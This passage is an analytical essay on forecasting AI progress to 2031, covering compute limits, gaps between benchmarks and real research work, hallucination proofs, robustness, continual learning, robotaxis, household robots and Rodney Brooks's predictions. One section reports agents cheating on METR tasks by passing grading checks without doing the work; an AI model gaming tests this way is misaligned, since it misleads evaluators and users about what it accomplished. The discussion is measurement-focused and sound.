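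Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has a different reason to expect a limit, which he gave in a published conversation with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

Narayanan argued that agents for jobs such as booking travel have to learn from their failures inside real organisations. Collecting those failures takes time, and few customers want to put up with them, so more chips and money wouldn't speed this up much. Cotra replied that training on games, code and simulations might carry over to such jobs and remove much of the delay. Narayanan agreed that strong evidence of this would count against his view.

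There is also good reason to doubt that any of these limits will slow progress much before 2031. Text was expected to run short by 2026, and the weak results from pretraining in 2024 had little effect on overall progress. METR found no sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress within a year. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* argued that computing, investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It named changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown, and automated research as a possible cause of faster progress.

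Developers' success in getting around past bottlenecks is limited evidence that they will get around future ones, though. They got around the shortage of text and the weak pretraining results by switching to methods that used more computing. That can't solve a shortage of computing, so they would have to make each calculation more useful.

As a rough calculation, suppose the computing used for training grows fourfold a year in 2027 and 2028, then 1.5-fold a year from 2029 to 2031. It would grow 54-fold in five years, compared with about 1,000-fold if fourfold growth had continued. If each doubling of computing adds the same amount of capability, computing would contribute 58% as much progress as on the old trend. Suppose also that computing and better methods each supplied half of progress on that trend. If methods keep improving at full speed, total progress would be 79% of the trend, or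 about four years' worth in five. If methods slow down equally, because testing them also takes computing, it would be about three years' worth.

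## The distance between test scores and real work

A forecaster could predict the test scores of 2031 correctly and still be wrong about which jobs a company can hand over to AI. Benchmark designers usually want tasks that a program can grade, so they write complete instructions, supply every file the model needs and decide in advance which answers are correct. At work, a researcher may type "the evaluation looks wrong, can you fix it?" The agent then has to find out which evaluation the researcher means and whether a colleague changed it on purpose last week. It may also need to use a system it hasn't been given access to. Its mistakes can do more harm than lowering a test score, since a wrong change to a training run can waste days of computing.

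Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that automatic grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science. METR tried to reduce this bias by adding more open-ended tasks in its November update. Models did worse than people on one of these tasks, which involved scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised that models do poorly on open-ended work.

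### Failures that have little to do with length

METR's time horizon assumes that agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. But agents fail some real tasks regardless of length, because the request is ambiguous or a tool is broken. Even a small share of such tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of well-prepared tasks that are 8 hours long, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.5. If it fails 15% of real tasks whatever their length, it must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes.

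| Share of tasks that fail at any length | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 55 hours |
| 10% | 3 hours | 40 hours |
| 15% | 70 minutes | 33 hours |
| 18% | 20 minutes | 29 hours |
| 20% | None | 27 hours |

The agent is equally skilled in every row, but its 80% horizon depends heavily on how well an organisation writes its requests and maintains its tools. Its 50% horizon changes much less. An organisation could therefore greatly lengthen the 80% horizon without a better model.

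### Where the 9 and 16 minutes come from

The gap is 41-fold at Google (9 minutes) and 33-fold at OpenAI (16 minutes). Naam also claims that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. He argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has lengthened slowly since June.

Naam estimates the benchmark time horizons in this comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that a five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon. The true gap is half as large as he says if this conversion overrates the newest models by five points, and twice as large if it underrates them by the same amount.

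OpenAI's figures come from tasks its research staff gave to coding agents. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if 20 of 100 tasks are uncertain and half of the other 80 succeed, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI also counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

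These tasks are not a random sample of research work, because staff chose what to delegate. OpenAI warned in November that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise in success, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Staff may have learned which requests agents handle well, which would raise the success rate even if the model didn't improve. But they may also have given agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's September report found that staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time, so the second effect is probably present too.

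Google published a similar chart, but it covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap there is growing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says people remain involved even where AI automates some components. That fits Naam's argument better than METR's finding at Anthropic does, though AI may help one company more than the other.

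Naam's critics can also object to how the two sides measure human time. METR uses testers who are new to each project, and Naam allows up to a tenfold difference for this. How much of the gap it explains depends on whom OpenAI had in mind when estimating human times. If OpenAI pictured a competent engineer who was also new to the project, the tenfold allowance is too generous and more of Naam's gap remains unexplained.

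### The gap at 50% success

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of his claim about growth. The calculation below uses 2 hours 50 minutes as the typical length of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 5 hours 40 minutes for the four-to-eight-hour tasks, then draws a straight line through the two success rates on the log-odds scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
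| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October matches Naam's 16 minutes, though partly by luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment. The 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months, as he argues. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's chart. Both results come from the same four success rates. The 80% estimates are much less reliable, because they extend the line to tasks less than a tenth as long as those in the two groups.

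The gap between benchmarks and work also looks smaller at 50% success. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal capability index, that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd means 50% success, that is 14 to 18 times OpenAI's implied horizon. If people who know the project are ten times as fast as METR's testers, the gap falls to less than twofold, and tasks that models fail regardless of length could explain the rest. If they are three times as fast, the gap is still about fivefold.

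Naam's evidence therefore strongly suggests that agents cannot yet finish a day's work reliably. It is weaker evidence that real-world ability is growing slowly, because that conclusion depends on the success rate and on only a few months of data.

For a forecast to 2031, the growth of the gap matters more than its present size. If benchmark horizons double every four months and the gap stays at 33-fold, or about five doublings, the horizon on real tasks would reach each level about 20 months after the benchmark horizon does. Starting from 16 minutes, the 80% horizon on real tasks would reach about 8,700 hours after five years, or more than four years of one person's work. If it doubled only every eight months, it would reach about 48 hours, even with the same benchmark forecast.

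### Few long tasks, and several ways to count cheating

METR's measurements are also less certain than a smooth curve makes them look. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least 8 hours, but only to 31. If a model succeeds on about half of those 31, its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%. At the slope assumed above, the estimate of its horizon could then be off by a factor of about two and a half in either direction. Kinniment and colleagues addressed the shortage with longer tasks in their November update, but they also wrote in its title that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

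Cheating also makes test scores uncertain. An agent may pass the grading program's checks without doing the task, and evaluators then have to decide how to count the attempt. METR got three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating.

The way evaluators count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon severalfold. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 eight-hour tasks honestly, fails 25 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 75% if cheating counts as success, 64% if evaluators exclude those attempts, and 45% if cheating counts as failure. With the same slope as before, the corresponding 50% horizons are 37, 18 and 6 hours. The 37-hour figure is plainly wrong for a user who needs the work done. The 6-hour figure may understate the model's skill, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on.

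### What the SWE-bench audit found

SWE-bench Verified looks closer to ordinary work because its 500 problems come from real software projects, but solutions are still graded by automated tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

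These faults distort scores in opposite directions. A programmer who solved every problem correctly might score only 84%, but a model that remembered the original solutions could pass even the faulty tests. The faulty tests may partly explain why the AI Digest forecast for this benchmark was too high.

A later rise in the score could also come from either better programming or better recall. Only better programming would help AI maintain a company's private software, which is not in any model's training data.

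### An audit of the evidence behind forecasts

Forecasters have few independent measurements to offset the problems with single benchmarks. For *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit with evidence up to 12 August 2026, Fabricio Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems and found both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% time horizon for only seven. Developers had released no usable compute figure for any of the closed models from 2026 in the sample. METR had measured none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

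Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to drawing all the results from fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks or methods share a bias, adding 20 more of its measurements won't reveal it. Only four of the 71 results came from field experiments, which study people doing their work. Costa chose which systems to analyse and did not try to list every release, so these proportions describe only his sample.

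The audit also compared METR's original suite with its January 2026 replacement, using the seven models that METR had tested on both. Each doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. A horizon that doubled every seven months on the old suite would therefore double every 5.8 months on the new one for the same models. With only seven models, the second figure could be anywhere from 5.0 to 6.9 months. Someone who compares doubling times from the two suites could easily mistake part of the difference for faster progress. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% mismatch between two versions of the suite would take about 31 models tested on both.

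### More code, and somewhat more software

An agent can also succeed at a task without making the organisation much more productive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding was about 36% of the work, Amdahl's law implies that doing it 2.8 times as fast would speed up releases by 30%. The remaining work might include planning, review and finding out what users want. The extra code may also be less valuable than the old code, and we can't separate the two explanations using these totals.

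In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do a total of 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

That result is now old. In February 2026, METR estimated from a follow-up with newer tools that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR distrusted the estimates because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they expected it to help with. The true gain was therefore probably larger than measured.

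OpenAI's staff value their agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep leading agents for three months. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae. Both polls asked about hypothetical trades. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated similar polls at Anthropic as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company.

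Records of what people do are better evidence, but they can also mislead. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown a matching increase in scientific output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may explain only part of the increase. A narrower measure, attendance at office hours, is easier to interpret. Several teams held these sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments, but fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents probably save time on fixing experiments, even if they can't yet run a research project.

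Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% on communication, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure. It adds that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction. This happens even in mathematics, where standards are unusually clear. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, and within a day it withdrew three after a sign error undermined an argument and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. Those are small numbers beside 722, but someone had to look for the errors, and unlike most office work, many of the manuscripts came with proofs that software can check.

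None of this contradicts METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR based that estimate on an index of easily checked tasks and warns that it may overstate the real gain. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed.

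### What a forecast of usefulness should specify

The success rate that makes an agent worth using depends on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its result. Suppose a researcher needs 3 hours for a task, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and instructing and checking it takes 45 minutes. If the researcher redoes the failures from scratch, the average task takes 2 hours 22 minutes, a saving of 38 minutes. On a 10-minute task with 80% success, 8 minutes of instructing and checking would cancel out the saving. An agent can therefore be more useful on long tasks it often fails than on short ones it usually completes, so Naam's 80% horizon can understate how useful agents are.

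Hidden errors can reverse that conclusion. If one in 20 of the longer tasks leaves an unnoticed mistake that later takes 20 hours to repair, the average loss is an hour per task, more than the 38 minutes saved. Forecasters should therefore assume that AI needs a higher success rate in medicine or banking than in drafting experiments, even if the tasks take equally long.

A definition of success also has to account for human help. In OpenAI's data for the first half of 2026, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. Suppose an agent finishes 35 of 100 tasks alone and another 35 after a researcher answers a short question. Its success rate is 70% for a company that wants an assistant, but 35% for one that wants to run agents overnight.

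The source of the tasks matters just as much. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August, meaning that Claude completed most of a task under supervision. OpenAI says that in October agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff chose to delegate. The higher figure doesn't show that OpenAI's agents do more, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all work, including tasks that staff might not have delegated. Anthropic's figure is also weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings.

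Cost limits how much companies use an agent, even when it succeeds. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, more than most employers spend on a skilled employee. Prices may fall a long way by 2031, but a forecast of ability alone isn't enough to tell whether an ordinary company will be able to afford the agents.

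A forecast that covers these points might read: "By the end of 2029, agents will complete 80% of a random sample of two-to-four-hour tasks from software firms, without human help, for under $50 each, as judged by the firms' own engineers a month later." The random sample prevents firms from choosing only tasks that suit agents, and the month's delay gives hidden errors time to appear. Settling such a forecast would cost far more than settling one about a benchmark score, which may be why forecasters rarely make them.

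## Problems on which progress has stalled

Most of the abilities discussed so far are improving, even where test scores exaggerate them. Forecasters also have to identify which problems will remain unsolved in 2031. That depends on whether the obstacle is a proof of impossibility, the amount of computation required, a missing method, or a lack of engineering, money or permission.

### Systems that no algorithm can learn from data

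A dynamical system, such as a pendulum or an idealised ocean current, moves from its present state to the next by a fixed rule, xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ). Scientists often don't know F, so they try to learn how the system behaves from measurements. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) asked when enough data guarantees the right answer.

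One popular method is based on the Koopman operator, K. If F takes the system from its current state x to the next, K takes a measurable quantity g, such as temperature, and gives its value one step later, so (Kg)(x) = g(F(x)). K is linear even when F isn't, which lets scientists split a complicated system into simple patterns. Each pattern φ has a number λ, with φ(xₙ) ≈ λⁿφ(x₀). If λ is 0.9, the pattern shrinks by 10% a step, and about 12% of it remains after 20 steps. If λ is a complex number, the pattern can also oscillate. The set of all these numbers, the spectrum, describes much of the system's long-run behaviour.

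Colbrook and colleagues proved that for two ordinary-looking classes of system, no algorithm can find the spectrum of every member, even with unlimited data. One class contains continuous, reversible, area-preserving motions of a disk. The other contains smooth, reversible maps of a line segment, with known bounds on their steepness. A randomized algorithm can't guarantee more than a 50% chance of success across either class.

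Roughly, the proof constructs an opponent that waits until the algorithm has enough data to settle on an answer, then alters a part of the system the data don't cover. Those data still fit the altered system, but the answer is now wrong. Each time the algorithm corrects itself, the opponent makes another change, so the estimates never settle.

The 50% in this result is the chance that the algorithm ever converges on a system built to defeat it, not the accuracy of forecasts about systems that scientists encounter in practice. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists reveal limits of AI* overstates the result by saying the 50% means that AI can do no better than guess.

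The theorem also stops applying if scientists know a little more. Each class of systems it covers lacks one condition that the other has. If a system meets both conditions, so that it preserves volume and scientists know a limit on how abruptly F can change, an algorithm by Colbrook and colleagues always converges and calculates a bound on its own error.

Researchers tested their methods on satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. For forecasts more than a month ahead, the methods predicted the location of ice more accurately than IceNet, a deep-learning model, and SEAS5, a leading physical model. Training took less than a second on a laptop, while IceNet took over a day on a graphics processor. The theorem that there are systems on which every algorithm fails gave no reason to expect failure here, because nobody has shown that Arctic ice is one of those systems.

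No method will ever be able to learn every system from data, however good AI becomes, but forecasts of particular systems can still improve quickly. Colbrook and colleagues say that the difficult systems they describe are not rare, so a scientist starting on an unfamiliar system has good reason to check first whether it meets the conditions for being learned from data.

### Must language models state falsehoods?

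Colbrook and colleagues suggest that chaos might help explain hallucinations, the plausible false statements that language models produce. In a chaotic system, a tiny change at the start leads to large differences later. Similarly, a small change to a prompt can lead to a very different answer. But the researchers don't prove anything about language models, and sensitivity to the prompt doesn't by itself explain why an answer is false, since two very different answers can both be true.

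A separate proof covers language models directly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) restates and strengthens a 2024 result by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, which shows that every language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions. Roughly, the proof numbers all possible programs and all possible questions, then defines the right answer to question n as something that none of the first n programs would output. Program 21 is therefore wrong on question 21 and on every question after it. Since a language model is also a program, it is wrong on every question from its own number onwards.

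Infinitely many questions can together be very unlikely to come up. If question n comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ, the chance that program 21 is asked question 21 or any later one is about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that developers can make the probability of hallucination as small as they like, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be. But their proof assumes nothing about the structure of language, so the data required could be far more than exists. Neither theorem gives the error rate of a real model, and the "truth" in Xu's proof is artificial, constructed only to contradict the programs.

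Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a bound that is closer to practice. They consider a base model, one that has had only pretraining, and use its probabilities to sort an even mix of true and false statements. The share of false statements among those the model generates is then at least

2 × (share it sorts wrongly) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid answers to a question, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so V/E is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly, at least 19.5% of the birthdays it states are false.

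Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. For facts like these, the error rate depends on how many appear only once in the training data. If 20% do, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. The exact minimum is lower by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. That makes it about 19% with a billion examples, but only about 8% with a million.

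The lower bound on hallucination rates applies only to well-calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. They think hallucinations survive later training mainly because of how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

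One proposed remedy for guessing is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would gain 0.3 points on average without the deduction, but with it loses 6, so the model scores better by abstaining.

Scores on a test that penalises wrong answers have risen fast. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining, and the final score is on a scale from −100 to 100. In November 2025 the best model scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. Earlier in 2026, the best score on *All evaluations*, the results page of Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, was 33. It then rose to 44 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis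 now ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54.

A model can score high without having learned to abstain when it can't answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and scores 46, so it must get 22% wrong and abstain on only 10%. It gives wrong answers to more than two thirds of the questions it can't answer correctly. Its score is high mainly because it answers so many questions correctly. By contrast, according to Artificial Analysis, a very small model at one point had the lowest rate of wrong answers to questions it couldn't answer correctly, 1%. It presumably declined to answer nearly all of them.

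The test's one-point deduction corresponds to a confidence target of only 50%. With a target of 90%, Fable 5.1 would gain 68 points and lose 198 on every 100 questions, unless it became more cautious when told about the penalty. Training models to adjust in this way has been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method failed to produce different behaviour for different targets, and presents a new one that is meant to do so.

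Hallucination is still a problem in late 2026, but it is changing quickly, and the proofs give no reason to expect error rates in 2031 to match today's.

### When someone picks the hardest case

Worst-case difficulty matters far more when somebody chooses hard cases on purpose, and encryption relies on such cases. In RSA, the owner of a key multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. Anyone who could factor the product back into those primes could read the owner's messages, but known methods take far too long on ordinary computers. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a superhuman AI can't break the laws of computational complexity. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so a fast method may exist, and an AI might discover it.

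Since 1994, when Peter Shor published a fast factoring method for quantum computers, people have expected those machines to break RSA encryption. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reviews their progress in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). A quantum computer factored 15, a four-bit number, in 2001. By late 2024 the record was 35 bits, while RSA keys have at least 1,024 bits. Brooks says that reaching that size at this pace could take another 500 years, and a linear extrapolation gives over 700. These estimates show how slow progress has been, but they are poor forecasts of the date because better error correction could change the pace abruptly.

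In 2013 researchers discovered that an attacker could make an image classifier mistake one object for another with changes too small for a person to notice. Each pixel changes only slightly, but an image has thousands of pixels and the effects add up. Since then, researchers have wanted a classifier that gives the same answer under every change below a certain size.

Ordinary testing does little to show whether a classifier can withstand a deliberate attack. If one in a million permitted changes fools the classifier, someone who tries 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, but an opponent searches deliberately. For a decade, researchers published defences that had withstood every attack they tried, and other researchers then broke many of them by studying how they worked. Some had only made the weak points harder to find.

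The most durable defence is to train the classifier on altered images. This takes much more computing, makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training. Other methods can prove that no change within a set limit will alter the classifier's answer, but the limit is usually small.

In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters expected too much progress on the benchmark for adversarial robustness, which tests whether a model can still classify images that have been slightly altered to fool it. People recognise the altered images easily, so the task can't be impossible in general, but researchers have lacked a method. Progress was slow up to 2025. The problem is harder for language models, because a "small" change to a text is difficult to define and an agent may read a web page written to mislead it.

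### Learning without forgetting

A neural network may lose old skills when it is trained on a new task, as if a person forgot how to drive after learning Spanish. This happens because the training changes the same numbers, called weights, that the old skills depend on. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. Solving it would let an AI system keep learning from experience for as long as it is in use.

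One approach, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for old skills. Training then minimises

(error on the new task) + Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task and Fᵢ is its importance to that task. Suppose there are two weights, with importances of 10 and 0.1. The new task requires their sum to rise by 2, and its error is the square of the shortfall. Ordinary training raises each weight by 1, which damages the old skill. With the penalty, the important weight rises by only about 0.02 and the other by 1.8, so the model learns most of the new task and keeps the old one.

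Protecting the weights that matter for old tasks keeps a model from forgetting those tasks, as long as it has unimportant weights left for new ones. After many tasks, most weights matter for something, and the model either forgets old tasks or stops learning new ones. Mixing old examples into the new training is effective, but developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Companies that develop large language models mostly avoid the problem of getting a model to keep learning after training. They release a new model every few months, and between releases, software saves notes about a user and adds them to later prompts. Notes work well for facts and preferences but much less well for skills, because someone who has done a job for six months knows more than they could write down.

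In 2018 Brooks predicted that a conversational agent with long-term context would appear in laboratories no earlier than 2023 and in products around 2025. In January 2026 he judged that he had been too optimistic. He thinks language models would need a memory of past episodes and probably continuous updating, and that both still need work. A more lenient judge might count the prediction as correct, because chatbots with saved notes can recall a conversation from months ago.

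AI agents' ability to learn from experience is improving slowly, while the substitutes for it are improving faster. Good notes and a very long prompt may be enough for many jobs in 2031. If they aren't, employers will have very capable agents that carry over nothing from one day to the next except what is in those notes and prompts.

### Driverless cars

Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and by his count none of those had come true by January 2026. He uses a strict standard, counting a car as self-driving only if it needs no help from people.

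By the end of 2025, Waymo, controlled by Google's parent, Alphabet, ran taxis with no driver on board in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. One estimate put its fleet at about 1,800 cars in August of that year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from mid-2026, Rodney Brooks expects Waymo to reach its target of ten cities by the end of 2026. But in May Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to a traffic jam that lasted for hours in San Francisco.

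Waymo's competitors are well behind. General Motors closed its Cruise service in December 2024, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Amazon's Zoox covers small areas. Tesla's taxis still had a safety driver on board or in a car behind them when Brooks wrote his update.

Waymo's cars request advice from a remote worker when they are unsure, and Brooks says people believe this happens every few miles. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but they often requested confirmation first. The requests piled up until stationary cars blocked the streets.

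Suppose each car normally requests help every 20 minutes and each answer takes one minute. One worker can then look after at most 20 cars. If a power cut makes every car request help every two minutes, that worker can look after only two. Hiring more people to cover power cuts would be expensive, because they would have little to do on a normal day. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without help.

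The remaining obstacles are mostly unusual situations, the cost of human help, and the limited patience of city governments. Experience and money can ease all three, so driverless taxis belong with the problems that have a known method. The service is no longer stalled. If Waymo has ten cities at the end of 2026 and doubles the number each year, it will pass 50 during 2029, many years later than the forecasts of 2015 to 2020 implied but well before 2031. However, none of the ten cities gets much snow, and Waymo has not said when it will start in places that do.

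### Household robots

Brooks is much more pessimistic about robots for the home. He has unusual experience with them, having co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In 2018 he predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US home. In mid-2026 he reported that none had done so yet. The best wheeled robots navigate impressively on one floor but can't climb a step. Videos of humanoid robots in homes are usually shot on film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

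Care for elderly people is one of the main reasons companies give for building humanoid robots. According to Brooks, nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of the basic tasks, such as helping someone out of bed or onto a toilet. A robot heavy enough to support a person is dangerous if it falls on them. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power, but cutting the power to a robot balancing on two legs may make it fall. Several manufacturers have switched to lighter robots, which are safer but too weak for this work.

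Dexterity is another difficulty for robots. People can find a key in a pocket by touch, or hold three small objects while picking up a fourth. Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data for teaching robots such skills, because their training methods ignore or cancel out the forces and inertia that matter in handling real objects. He also suggests, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. Suction grippers have improved a lot since 2018 and are now much better than robot hands at picking items out of a jumbled pile, but they can't do tasks such as buttoning a shirt.

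Robots also can't practise as easily as language models. If each attempt at loading a dishwasher takes two minutes, one robot would need almost four years of non-stop work to make a million attempts. A rich company could buy a thousand robots and finish in about a day and a half, but people would still have to empty the dishwashers, replace broken plates and decide which attempts had succeeded.

By this account, general household robots are still stalled, although some components are improving. Brooks sells warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for attention, and he excludes small four-legged robots from his test because he considers them unsafe around children. But some people in the humanoid business agree with him. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal quoted several company leaders who said the robots were overhyped and not yet well-defined products. Another chief executive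 has predicted that 10% of US homes will have humanoids by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. The industry's home models still rely on a remote operator.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

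Hinton's reasoning about the technology was sensible. Reading a scan is largely pattern recognition, where neural networks had just made their biggest gains. Researchers later built systems that matched specialists at finding particular abnormalities in test images, and regulators approved hundreds of such tools. Yet in 2025 hospitals still employed radiologists and were trying to hire more. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

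An AI system that detects one disease covers a small part of what can appear on a scan, and it may do worse on images from another hospital's machines. Radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Suppose reading scans takes up 40% of their time and AI halves it. By Amdahl's law, each radiologist can then handle 25% more patients. If demand grows by 5% a year, it will outgrow that gain in less than five years, and hospitals will need at least as many radiologists as before.

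Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was riskier than his forecast. Specialist training takes about five years in the United States, so if hospitals had followed his advice in 2016, they would have run short of new radiologists from about 2021. If they had ignored it and his forecast had been right, some young doctors would have had to retrain. A forecaster can think an advance is likely and still advise against making a profession's future depend on when it arrives.

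Up to 2025, AI spread quickly in radiology as an aid but was slow to replace radiologists. Some of the obstacles to replacement are institutional, so a better image model wouldn't remove them all. The more general models of 2026 could weaken the argument that AI tools are too narrow to replace radiologists, since one model might examine a whole scan and discuss it with a doctor.

### How Brooks's own forecasts have done

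Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year.

| Prediction from 2018 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI emerges between 2023 and 2027, from work already published | Large language models in 2023, based on a 2017 paper | Right, though he didn't know what it would be |
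| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | Waymo expected to reach ten in 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right by a wide margin |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points no earlier than 2032 | Something close to it in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Wrong for most passengers; he doesn't count it, because people help the cars |
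| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that brings a parcel from a van into a house, no earlier than 2025 | None by mid-2026 | Right as worded, but he had expected faster progress |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031 | No city has seriously considered it, except perhaps Singapore | Probably too optimistic |

He thinks his predictions have held up well and were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. He has a better record on robots and cars than the executives on his chart.

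Brooks's record is still weaker evidence than the table suggests. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a forecaster can often be right just by naming late dates. Brooks gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. He also judges the results himself, and the taxi prediction shows how much a result can depend on the definition.

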